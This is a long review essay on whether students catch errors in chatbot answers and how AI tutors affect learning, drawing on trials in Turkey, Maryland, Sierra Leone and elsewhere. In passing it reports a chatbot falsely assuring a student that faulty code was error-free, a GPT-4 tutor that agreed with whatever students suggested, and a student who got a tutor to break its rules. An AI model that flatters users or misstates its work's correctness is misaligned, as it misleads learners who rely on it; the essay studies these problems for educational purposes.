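Prior knowledge most consistently explains who notices errors. It helped learners in the statistics study, the preregistered trial and the robot study. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023) reports that students judged ChatGPT's replies adequately when they knew enough physics. Students who knew less found it much harder to tell a complete solution from a reply that was not wrong but missed the main point.

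Knowledge may help learners accept good advice as much as it helps them reject bad advice. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 undergraduates 14 Python problems, each with a chatbot's recommendation. Six contained planted errors, such as an incorrect loop condition or a missing parenthesis. Students who rated their programming knowledge higher rejected fewer helpful recommendations (a correlation of −0.44). Self-rated knowledge did not correlate significantly with how often students followed bad recommendations, but 50 students are too few to rule out a modest effect.

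Learners who know the least about a subject are the least likely to notice errors in a fluent AI answer. The review *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) describes this problem and cites a study of novice programmers in which stronger students could ignore poor suggestions, but the same suggestions led struggling students further astray. In one case from *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), a chatbot repeatedly failed to correct faulty code, then told the student that the code was already free of errors, so the exercise had no solution. A student who trusted the chatbot could have concluded that the teacher had made the mistake.

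Knowing that fluent answers can be wrong doesn't give students a way to test them. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students recognised that AI can be "deceptively confident", yet most relied on their impression of a reply to spot errors. Some looked for answers that didn't make sense. That would catch a contradiction, but a wrong date or formula can make sense to someone who doesn't know the right one.

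Checking also takes effort, and many tools make it easier to accept an answer than to check it. Tao and colleagues point out that commercial writing assistants often return a long list of changes and ask whether to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, while choosing among the changes means evaluating each one. In *Unreflected Acceptance*, 42 percent of students' prompts to ChatGPT were physics questions they had pasted in unchanged. A comparison group using a search engine nearly always picked out keywords or broke the question into parts. Both groups did badly, with the search engine group averaging 1.8 points out of 12 and the ChatGPT group 1.0.

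Motivation can make people more careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped saying that they didn't know. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right. Financial consequences partly restored their willingness to admit doubt. However, incentives don't make up for a lack of knowledge. The statistics learners could earn a bonus for reporting errors and still missed most of them.

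Learners also need to find out when they have been misled. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people saw the true answer after each round and adjusted their reliance on the AI within a few rounds. A pupil doing homework may not learn that an answer was wrong until the teacher marks it, if at all.

Without such feedback, a learner who misses errors may come away satisfied. Pitts and colleagues found that students who followed more bad recommendations trusted the chatbot more afterwards, with a correlation of 0.44. They suggest a "false-confidence loop", in which each accepted answer increases trust and reduces scrutiny of the next. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that students who hadn't noticed the errors had no reason to lose trust. Pitts and colleagues measured trust in this chatbot only once, at the end, so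 they can't tell whether it grew with each answer.

### Why distrust may not change behaviour

*Learners Do Not Trust GenAI, but They Find It Useful Anyway* (Farhan and Eaton, 2026) analysed interviews with 35 students who had completed a first-year writing course at the University of Toronto Mississauga. Twenty-four said they did not trust AI because its output was unreliable, and their concerns included the poor quality of the sources it offered. Students still used AI and valued it as quick help with their learning. They talked more about when to use it than about how to evaluate what it produced.

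The interviews took place between August 2023 and January 2024, so the students were describing older chatbots. The students reported their own habits, and nobody tested how many errors they caught.

Accepting a chatbot's answer may be rational for a student who is less likely than the chatbot to be right and has no good way to check. General distrust helps only if it leads students to check the chatbot's answers, for example by looking up a source, or to avoid using it for tasks it does badly.

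Pitts and colleagues asked students before the task whether they worried about incorrect advice or becoming dependent on AI. The students' answers did not correlate significantly with how often they later followed bad recommendations.

Seeing errors doesn't always lead students to check AI answers. In *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026), 84 percent of students reported receiving incorrect or confusing answers, and 35 percent agreed that they relied on output without fully understanding it. When students described their difficulties in their own words, over-reliance came up only twice in the 103 responses. Students may not regard it as a difficulty, because it makes the immediate task easier.

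Students may also notice a mistake and excuse it. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) compared computer science students' reactions to tutors they perceived as human or AI. Noticing a mistake lowered their opinion of the tutor, but they usually excused or downplayed it, particularly if the tutor admitted and corrected it. One student's AI tutor approved a description that said the opposite of what the code did. The student realised this only after seeing model answers, and called the mistake "expected". Students reacted in much the same way to mistakes by tutors they perceived as human.

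### Planted errors and real error rates

Most of these experiments contain far more errors than a student would now meet in ordinary use. Half the answers in the engineering and robot studies, half the writing suggestions, and six of the 14 programming recommendations were wrong. These rates were closer to those in ordinary use a few years ago. KQED describes a 2024 study in which ChatGPT got 25 percent of basic algebra problems and 29 percent of statistics problems wrong when asked each problem once. The leading models of late 2026 do much better, although the error rate still depends on the material. When Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of physics questions, it was right 76 percent of the time in mechanics and 57 percent in electricity and magnetism.

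At the rates measured here, learners using a more accurate chatbot would reject far more right answers than they would accept wrong ones. A chatbot that is right 98 percent of the time would give 20 wrong answers and 980 right ones in 1,000. At the engineering students' rates, learners would accept about 2 of the wrong answers and reject about 206 of the right ones. At the writing students' rates, they would accept 13 wrong answers and reject about 186 right ones.

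The engineering students' high detection rate would also improve accuracy less than one might expect. If 60 percent of their replacement answers were right, as in the earlier illustrative calculation, checking would improve the final result only if the chatbot was right less than about 87 percent of the time. The limit is almost the same for the imaginary learner who caught only half of the errors but rejected fewer correct answers. The engineering students would raise GPT-5.1's mechanics score from 76 to about 83 percent, but they would lower a 98 percent score to about 91 percent.

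In practice, both rates would probably be lower with a chatbot that seldom errs, because students who have just seen several wrong answers are quicker to suspect the next one. The high detection rates in the robot and engineering studies are therefore better evidence of what students can do when alert than of what they usually do.

Rare errors also do less damage on average. In the statistics study, practice accuracy was about 35 percentage points lower for learners who encountered errors. If a chatbot misled learners on only 2 percent of problems and lowered their accuracy by that much on each, their average score would fall by less than one percentage point. The loss could be larger if a wrong idea from one problem carried over to others, and learners who encountered an error would still lose more than the average.

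Planting so many errors lets researchers observe enough wrong answers in a small study. If a chatbot is wrong 2 percent of the time, they would need about 5,000 answers to see how students respond to 100 wrong ones. In a classroom study, thirty pupils who each asked ten questions a week would produce that many in about 17 weeks, but someone would then have to check every answer to find the errors.

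## What students learn when AI gives them answers

A student could catch every error in a chatbot's answers and still learn little, because the chatbot did the work. Several trials have tested whether students learn less when they hand over the work. The findings range from a clear loss to a sizeable gain, depending on the tool and how teachers use it.

### A plain chatbot and a hint-giving tutor in Turkey

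The best-known trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes from grades 9 to 11. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, in 2025.

Each class had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15 percent of the term's mathematics. A teacher first reviewed a topic at the board. The students then worked on practice problems, and finally took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

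Only the practice period differed between classes. The control group had the textbook and their notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat window much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with guardrails (built-in limits on the help it gave).

One practice problem asked for the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base received the problem and a short instruction to help the student solve it. GPT Tutor also received the answer (2x − 3y + 13 = 0), the steps leading to it, and a warning that students might give the slope of the original line as 2 instead of 2/3. Teachers had prepared this material for every problem. GPT Tutor also had instructions to ask for the student's own work first, to start with as little help as possible, and never to give the full solution.

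During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the control group. The working-paper version, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores behind these percentages. In the table, each AI group's score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's tool.

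| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base (plain chatbot) | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The 17 percent loss amounts to 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1 mark to about 10, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

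GPT Tutor largely removed the harm but did not clearly raise exam scores. Its estimated effect on the exam was −0.4 marks, with an interval from about −3 to +2, so a gain of even 0.1 standard deviations (2.8 marks) looks unlikely. Yet these students had scored more than twice as high as the control group shortly before.

The students did not notice the gap between how well they did in practice and how much they learned. Students who used GPT Base didn't think they had done worse on the exam or learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better.

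### Copying or being misled

GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. Bastani and colleagues sent the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", to GPT Base ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. GPT Base gave the right answer 51 percent of the time. It made a logical error in 42 percent of its replies and an arithmetic error in 8 percent.

GPT Base, the plain chatbot, could have harmed exam scores by teaching students wrong methods or by letting them copy answers without practising. Bastani and colleagues think copying was the main cause. Students with GPT Base did worse on practice problems where the chatbot tended to make logical errors, but the researchers found no evidence that they also did worse on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, although high-school students who read the working should have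 found arithmetic errors easier to correct. The students' messages also fit this explanation. Those with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer, while those with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem and, over the four sessions, increasingly asked for help or offered their own attempts.

Students in the GPT Base group were in effect learners in the loop. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so even the ordinary check assumed in the earlier accuracy calculation would have improved their scores. For some problems, students could also test the answer reliably. In the parallel-line problem, substituting x = −2 and y = 3 into 2x − 3y + 13 gives 0, so the line passes through the point, and 2x − 3y is unchanged from the original line, so the slope is right.

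Few students seem to have checked this way. The group averaged 42 percent in practice, below the chatbot's 51 percent, though the comparison is rough because graders marked students' work against a rubric. According to the researchers' statistical model, GPT Base raised practice scores by about 36 marks on problems it always solved correctly. On problems where it always made a logical error, students would have scored about 9 marks lower than the control group, which had only the textbook.

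GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a leading model of late 2026 would get far more of these problems right. Students who copied from it would do better in practice, but the effect on their exam results is less clear. If copying caused the harm, a more accurate chatbot might increase it by giving students even less reason to work anything out. But in the same statistical model, the estimated exam loss on problems that GPT Base always solved correctly was only 3.5 marks, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The trial is therefore good evidence that an unreliable chatbot harmed learning, but weaker evidence that a reliable one would.

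### An assistant that few students used

A trial at the University of Maryland found a larger loss, but its result is much harder to interpret. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. They randomly chose 15 instructors to add the university's Virtual Study Assistant to their course websites, while the other 15 taught the same or similar courses without it. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor had selected.

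Among sections of the same course, students whose instructor offered the assistant finished with grades 0.37 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29, which chance could more easily explain. These students' recorded participation in online coursework, such as quizzes, discussions and assignment submissions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college.

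However, only about 15 percent of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40 percent of those had just one session (Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*). Bartanen, an education professor, argues that such low use should have produced an effect close to zero. A rough calculation supports this. If using the assistant caused the whole loss of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, users would have had to lose an average of about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 ÷ 0.15). That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 percent, in many cases after a single session.

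The University of Maryland's own summary, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but never used it. Something other than the assistant's answers must have lowered those students' grades. Perhaps introducing the assistant changed how instructors taught, or made students more willing to use other chatbots. With only 15 instructors in each group, the groups may also have differed by chance in how strictly instructors marked or how much coursework they set online.

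Students who used the assistant mostly asked for information, explanations or solutions, which made up about 74 percent of requests in Liu and colleagues' classification. Another 11 percent were for practice or test preparation, and only 0.7 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. The assistant had a tutor mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of term, so the trial provides very little evidence about AI tutoring with guardrails.

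Maryland has not extended the assistant to the whole campus. Jennifer King Rice, the provost and a co-author of the paper, said, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The large estimates are a reason to run another trial, but they are poor evidence that using an AI tutor lowers grades.

### AI in lessons that teachers run

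Students in Sierra Leone who used AI during class learned more. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports on Google's eight-week trial of its own product, Gemini's Guided Learning, with 1,763 junior secondary students at 12 schools in Port Loko District. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Google's researchers randomly assigned 48 mathematics classrooms either to use Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons or to continue with standard teaching.

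Students in the Guided Learning classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more in mathematics than the control group. By Kraft's thresholds for standardised tests, that would be a large effect. Google equates it to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress. That conversion implies students there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year, so the figure in years depends as much on their slow normal progress as on the gain from the AI.

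The tool behaved more like GPT Tutor than GPT Base. Guiding questions appeared in 76 percent of its messages and direct solutions in 2 percent. The share of students' questions that sought a solution fell from 25 percent in the first week to 10 percent by the last. The trial had no comparison chatbot, so it can't show whether the guardrails caused that drop.

Teachers designed the lessons, set the objectives and led the discussions. Many said they had moved from lecturing to walking around the room and supporting pairs of students. The gain therefore reflects the combined effect of the AI and a new way of teaching, and a control group that made the same change without Gemini might also have gained something. The analysis also covered only 1,423 students, 81 percent of those enrolled.

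Students who started with stronger mathematics gained the most. In Guided Learning, students are expected to answer questions and attempt the next step, which is easier for those who already know part of the topic. This pattern would follow from Kirschner, Sweller and Clark's argument about beginners, though better reading or more confidence with computers could also explain it. A school cannot assume from an average gain that AI will help its weakest pupils catch up.

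Evidence from Arizona also supports AI practice that teachers assign, but it is only correlational. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study led by Jing Liu, which covered 6,000 middle-school pupils whose district adopted a mathematics website called Goblins. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped pupils with each step, using text, speech and a shared whiteboard. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end state-style assessment than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

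More motivated pupils may simply have used Goblins more. A clearer finding is that half of the pupils did at least two problems a week, compared with the 5 percent or so who typically use educational software as its makers recommend. Two problems a week is a low threshold, though, and only 6 percent used Goblins for half an hour a week.

Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, equates the difference on this standardised test to about three months of learning and hopes to commission a randomised trial.

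### Accurate answers and good teaching

An AI tutor can be accurate and still teach less well than a person. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the University of Cambridge's publishing and examinations arm, compared AI with one-to-one human tuition in mathematics. Its *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 2026) describes the AI teaching as fast and largely accurate, but less effective than human tuition.

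The students were aged 16 and over and attended one college in England. Zhang Jiawei (2026) reports for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that AI tutoring may have helped them keep trying at hard problems, but that human teachers were better at helping them master those problems and at easing the stress of learning. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that the AI tool had difficulty giving high-quality feedback.

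Besides knowing the correct solution, a tutor giving feedback has to work out whether a pupil misunderstood the topic or just rushed, and then choose a question that will help. Models have had trouble diagnosing pupils' written work, which may partly explain the Cambridge result.

The study compares AI tutoring with one-to-one human tuition, a demanding standard and one most pupils don't get. It does not show that AI tutoring is worse than a textbook or no help at all, which are the alternatives many pupils have in the evening. The comparison matters more to governments deciding how to spend money on tutoring. Tes notes that the British government plans to offer AI tutors to disadvantaged students, while the researchers call the evidence base "lacking".

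### The wider evidence

Few studies can show how AI affects learning. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), searched more than 800 papers relevant to AI in schools and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 measured effects on students in American schools. Much of the research involved adults, took place in artificial conditions such as a single 20-minute session, or measured only short-term results.

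Within those limits, AI tools usually improved students' work in mathematics, programming and writing while students could use them, but results on later tests without AI were mixed. Tools that gave step-by-step guidance looked more promising than general-purpose chatbots. The review used papers collected by October 2025, so it predates the results from Maryland, Sierra Leone and Cambridge, but its conclusions fit them reasonably well.

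Unrestricted access to AI does not always harm learning. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, from 190researchblog, summarises a laboratory experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke with 334 university students preparing for an economics exam. Some had only textbook material, and others also had a tutor based on GPT-4. Unrestricted access to the tutor improved learning and did not lead students to read less.

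The results may differ from those in Turkey because students in the two studies were rewarded for different things. The Turkish students' practice scores counted towards their grades, so they benefited immediately from copying an answer. The economics students' reward was tied to the exam, which gave them a reason to use the tutor to understand the material. The two studies also differed in age group, subject and setting, so this explanation is still a guess.

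A smaller study at the University of Massachusetts Amherst compared two sections of an economics course. One received encouragement and structured guidance to use AI, and the other could not use it. The AI section was more engaged and confident, but exam scores did not differ measurably. The sections had 29 and 28 students, so the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.3 standard deviations in either direction.

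*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed logs of ordinary homework on ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform, and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they built. One of the researchers told FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science. The study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so other changes could account for part of the decline. Four of the authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

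### What the trials show about judging

The trials in Turkey, Maryland and Sierra Leone varied whether students had an AI tool, or whether it gave hints or answers. None randomly assigned some students to judge whether answers were correct and others not to. The trials therefore offer direct evidence about students handing work over to AI, but only indirect evidence about whether learners should keep judging the answers themselves.

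In Turkey, the hint-giving tutor did much of the judging for students. It was instructed to say whether a student's answer was correct, using the solution that teachers had supplied. If a student gave the right answer without any guidance, it asked them to explain how they had reached it. These students did more of the mathematics than those with the plain chatbot and performed better on the exam, though they had less need to decide for themselves whether a result was right.

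The trial therefore supports only the narrower claim that students should do the reasoning themselves, not that they must judge AI answers. Even this claim is uncertain, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It withheld solutions, and it had access to the correct ones. A chatbot that gave hints without an answer key might have misled students, and one that showed a correct worked solution might have taught them something.

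The trial doesn't show that checking AI answers is useless either. Students with GPT Base could have checked its answers, but most apparently copied them, so we can tell little from their exam scores about what they would have learned by checking.

### How people used the AI

Some evidence comes from comparing people who used the same AI assistant in different ways. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a set of Python tools they had never used. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

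The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower (0.74 standard deviations) on the 27-point quiz. They did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Those without AI also reported learning more.

Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
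|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

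The lowest-scoring group kept asking the assistant to find their mistakes or confirm that their code was right. They sent between 5 and 15 queries and took longer than any other group, but they let the assistant judge their code. Shen and Tamkin note that they relied on it to solve problems without clarifying their own understanding. A pupil who keeps asking a chatbot "Is this right?" is doing something similar.

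The two people with the highest scores also let the assistant write their code. Unlike the four who only delegated, they then questioned the assistant until they understood the result. This resembles the rebuilding step in Yan and Gašević's theory, in which a student turns an AI's answer into something they can explain. It also suggests that what learners do with the first answer may matter more than who produces it.

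These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working. Those who were struggling probably asked for more help with errors and would have scored lower anyway. The high-scoring patterns also look less impressive when compared with the programmers without AI, who averaged roughly two-thirds of the quiz points, about the same as those who asked the AI only conceptual questions.

The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and diagnose errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this taught them to debug. The breakdown by question type was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, people who let AI do the work while they are learning may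 become worse at finding errors, a skill they need to check AI's work later.

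## Classroom designs that make students judge AI output

Students tend to accept a chatbot's wrong answers unless something makes them judge those answers. Teachers and developers can change what students see, for example by adding a warning, or what students must do, such as solving the problem first. Most researchers who tried such designs measured what students did while they had the AI, and only a few tested them later without it.

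### Warnings and reminders

The simplest design is a notice that the AI can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested one in autumn 2025 with 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo (*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*). The students practised solving pairs of linear equations with a tutoring program in which a cartoon fox gave hints.

Three times during the practice, the researchers used a pop-up to ask the students to read Maddox's messages carefully. For twelve randomly chosen students in each class, they added that Maddox could make mistakes and that the students should think critically about his guidance. Maddox made no mistakes. The researchers had written every hint in advance, and the program worked the same way for both groups.

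The warned students asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step and the other group asked for 0.75, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time per step.

Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warned students may have doubted a hint and wanted another to clarify it, or may have become less sure of themselves. They also acknowledge that some may have overused the hints. A second hint from Maddox is a poor check on the first, just as asking a chatbot the same question again can repeat the same error. The experiment couldn't show whether the warning helped students catch mistakes, because the hints contained none. It also produced no result on learning, because cancelled classes kept many students from taking the final test.

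An experiment at a Canadian university in spring 2024 accidentally exposed students to wrong advice. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 computer science students a tutor based on GPT-4 for a databases assignment. The students first answered a question alone, then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor tended to agree with whatever a student suggested, and it handled the question badly, which included "None of these" as an option. After revising, students scored an average of 0.10 lower out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale.

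Some students used a version of the tutor that ended its replies with a reminder, such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy." They lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for students who saw no reminders. If the reminders had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 6 percent of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Students who saw reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words rather than 22, a statistically significant difference.

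A reminder that makes students stick to their first answer will help when the tutor is misleading and hurt when it is right. Bo and colleagues mostly saw the benefit because the tutor was so unreliable on the question they used. They also expect the effect may fade as students get used to the reminder.

The same experiment tested the effect of showing students how the tutor worked. Some had to spend at least 20 seconds on a page with the researchers' full instructions to the tutor. This did not protect their scores, but their confidence rose less, and fewer of them began by pasting in the question unchanged. It also tempted some to make the tutor break its rules. One student reported getting it to write code, which it had been instructed not to do.

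### Shorter replies and expressed doubt

After finding that statistics learners reported only about 15 percent of a chatbot's errors, Li, Song and colleagues tested two changes to the chatbot's replies: making them shorter and having them always express uncertainty. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), they report that shorter replies made learners better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy. One such error would be "The class average rose, so every student improved." In a short reply, the faulty conclusion is close to the statement it is supposed to follow from.

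Brevity should help less when the error is a wrong date or formula, which looks equally plausible in a short or long reply. Learners usually need another source to catch that kind of error, and those who got the shorter replies did not use other resources any more than before.

Learners whose chatbot always expressed uncertainty adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues concluded that the expressions of uncertainty needed to be more credible, and that learners who stopped using the chatbot needed another way to stay engaged with the material. Learners who stop using a chatbot also lose its correct answers, and if it sounds equally unsure about everything, they can't use its tone to decide which answers to accept.

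Constant doubt could make students' final answers less accurate, as the earlier formula shows. The students who reviewed suggestions for their own writing rejected 35 percent of the flawed ones and 19 percent of the sound ones. Suppose constant doubt raised both figures by 15 percentage points, the chatbot was right 90 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the students' replacements were right. Final accuracy would fall from about 85 to 81 percent, even though the students caught more errors.

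Doubt is more useful when it depends on how reliable each answer is. Jake Hofman of Microsoft Research, who worked with Kumar and colleagues on their maths experiments, has described a study in which people chose between pairs of cars using ordinary web search or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. When the AI tool was accurate, people worked about twice as fast with it as with ordinary search and chose about as well. When it gave a wrong figure, they "basically didn't notice". The researchers then highlighted parts of the replies according to confidence, which greatly reduced reliance on the wrong figures and left the other measures unchanged.

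That was a shopping task, and nobody tested what the participants learned. The highlighting also works only if the system's confidence is lower when it is wrong. A confident error would not be highlighted, and students who rely on the highlighting might check it even less.

There may also be a limit to how short a reply should be. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 working adults to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a critical-thinking test. The researchers had changed the conclusions of seven answers but left the reasoning intact. The steps might show that an argument did not depend on some assumption, while the stated conclusion was that it did. A reader who followed the steps could therefore catch the error without outside knowledge.

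| Length of the AI's answer | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 71% |
| Medium | 54% | 81% |
| Long | 31% | 80% |

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but the longest answer in the study had only 150 words, so an answer that a chatbot cuts from a page to a paragraph might still count as "long" by this standard. The pattern is also fragile, because only two or three of the seven wrong answers were of each length, and the medium ones may have dealt with easier questions. The confidence intervals are wide, running from 36 to 71 percent for wrong answers of medium length and from 17 to 49 percent for long ones.

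### Planted errors

Teachers can also give students errors to find, as they did long before chatbots by handing out worked solutions that contained a mistake. Nagashima and colleagues cite research on algebra in which students who explained and corrected wrong solutions could understand the material more deeply than students who studied only correct ones.

A teacher might hand out a chatbot's faulty solution to the equation 3(x − 2) = 12, say that one line is wrong, and ask why. Students then practise finding and explaining an error, but not deciding whether there is one. To practise that too, they could get five AI solutions without being told how many are wrong. The teacher could then count both the wrong and the correct solutions they rejected, because students who have just had a lesson on errors may start to see errors in correct work.

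In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) hid errors in chatbots that 115 pupils were building. About two-thirds of the pupils were in second or third grade, and the rest were aged 10 to 18. Each pupil gave a chatbot a purpose, a personality and a set of rules, then tested it by asking it questions.

While they did so, a separate model graded the pupil's instructions for clarity, coherence and how specific their limits were. If any of the three grades was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply so that it still read smoothly but was materially wrong. For example, a pupil who had written only "helps with maths" might get a false answer about brackets. The system stopped rewriting replies once the instructions were good enough. The mechanism was not shown on screen, and pupils could not turn it off.

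The version for older pupils included tools for checking the chatbot's answers. One button sent a reply to a second model, which reviewed each claim. Another put the same question to two models side by side. Pupils could set how confident the chatbot should sound, and a separate bar showed how confident the model was in its answer, so they could notice when the two differed.

In surveys before and after the workshops, the middle-school and high-school pupils reported a better understanding of AI and more awareness of its fluent false statements. These were self-ratings, and the study didn't measure how many errors the pupils could catch. The pupils had also been taught to detect such errors, and all of them used the system with the rewriting mechanism, so the surveys can't separate the effect of the planted errors from that of the lessons.

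Pupils may also wrongly conclude from this mechanism that a chatbot needs no checking if its instructions are clear. In this system, errors caused by the rewriting disappeared once a pupil wrote clear instructions, but ordinary chatbots can be wrong even when the instructions are clear.

Of the 34 hobby chatbots that the middle-schoolers made, ten were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil who made such a chatbot called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do". Elementary and middle-school pupils also made their chatbots sound more confident, while high-school pupils made theirs more open about their limits. Ozturk and colleagues suggest that the younger pupils may have taken a confident tone as a sign of trustworthiness. A lesson with planted errors might therefore need to begin by explaining that a chatbot can do what it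 was told to do and still be wrong.

### Attempting the problem first

A student who has already worked out x = 6 will notice that the chatbot's answer of 14/3 is different. Having their own answers to compare probably helped the children in the robot study spot the robot's mistakes.

The best evidence that trying first also helps learning comes from a 2023 study by Kumar and colleagues, in which 1,200 participants practised high-school maths problems. Some attempted each problem before they saw the correct answer, and others saw the answer first. Within each group, some saw only the answer and others also got an explanation written by a language model. Everyone then took a test on new problems without help.

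Kumar and colleagues found that participants who got explanations did better on the test than those who saw only answers, and that the benefit was largest among those who had tried the problems first. Explanations also tended to help people who read them before trying. Participants' descriptions of their work showed that they had adopted the strategies in the explanations. In a problem with an unspecified quantity, for instance, one version of the AI tutor suggested choosing a number and working from there, which is easier to remember than a formula.

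Participants learned more, as measured without AI, but they did not have to judge anything because the correct answer was on the screen with the explanation. The experiment supports trying first as a way to learn more from a good explanation, but it provides little evidence about whether trying first helps people catch a bad one.

Results in a real course were less encouraging. *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance* (Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues, 2024) reports on 145 students in a third-year database course in early 2023. About half were told to solve a problem first and then refine their solution with a GPT-3 chatbot. They averaged 56.9 on the homework, compared with 61.4 for the other students. On similar questions in the final exam two weeks later, they averaged 56.0 and the others 55.0. Both differences could be due to chance, and the researchers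 treated the study as exploratory. In their follow-up with 356 online workers solving maths problems, telling people to try first made no significant difference to how well they did with the AI's help.

Trying first also doesn't stop students from giving up a right answer. Bo and colleagues' students had all answered the database question alone before they saw the tutor, and their scores still fell when they revised. They could see that the tutor's answer differed from theirs, but not which was right. To find out, a student needs a test, such as substituting both values into the equation. A teacher could require this test only when the student's answer differs from the chatbot's, so that students don't have to check every answer.

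### Teaching students what to look for

Another approach is to teach students judgement. The simplest version is a page of advice, but this did not help in a trial of 572 students at the University of Nottingham. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Franco and colleagues gave the students a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice. Some could use ChatGPT freely, others could use it and also got brief written guidance on using it to learn, and a control group could only browse the web.

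On a test without AI, the group with guidance scored 0.12 standard deviations below the control group, and the group with free access scored 0.04 above it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions. The guidance apparently failed even though a reward for doing well on the test gave students a reason to follow it.

Students may benefit more if the tool makes them apply the advice to each reply. Lee and Yu (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, built a chatbot that asked students to say whether they would accept or adapt its suggestions and to write down why. The 44 students, most of them taking a master's course in instructional technology, used it for their final projects. From the students' reasons and conversations, Lee and Yu identified eight "lenses" for judging AI output. They present these as a framework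 for critical AI literacy, the ability to question what an AI produces and decide how to use it.

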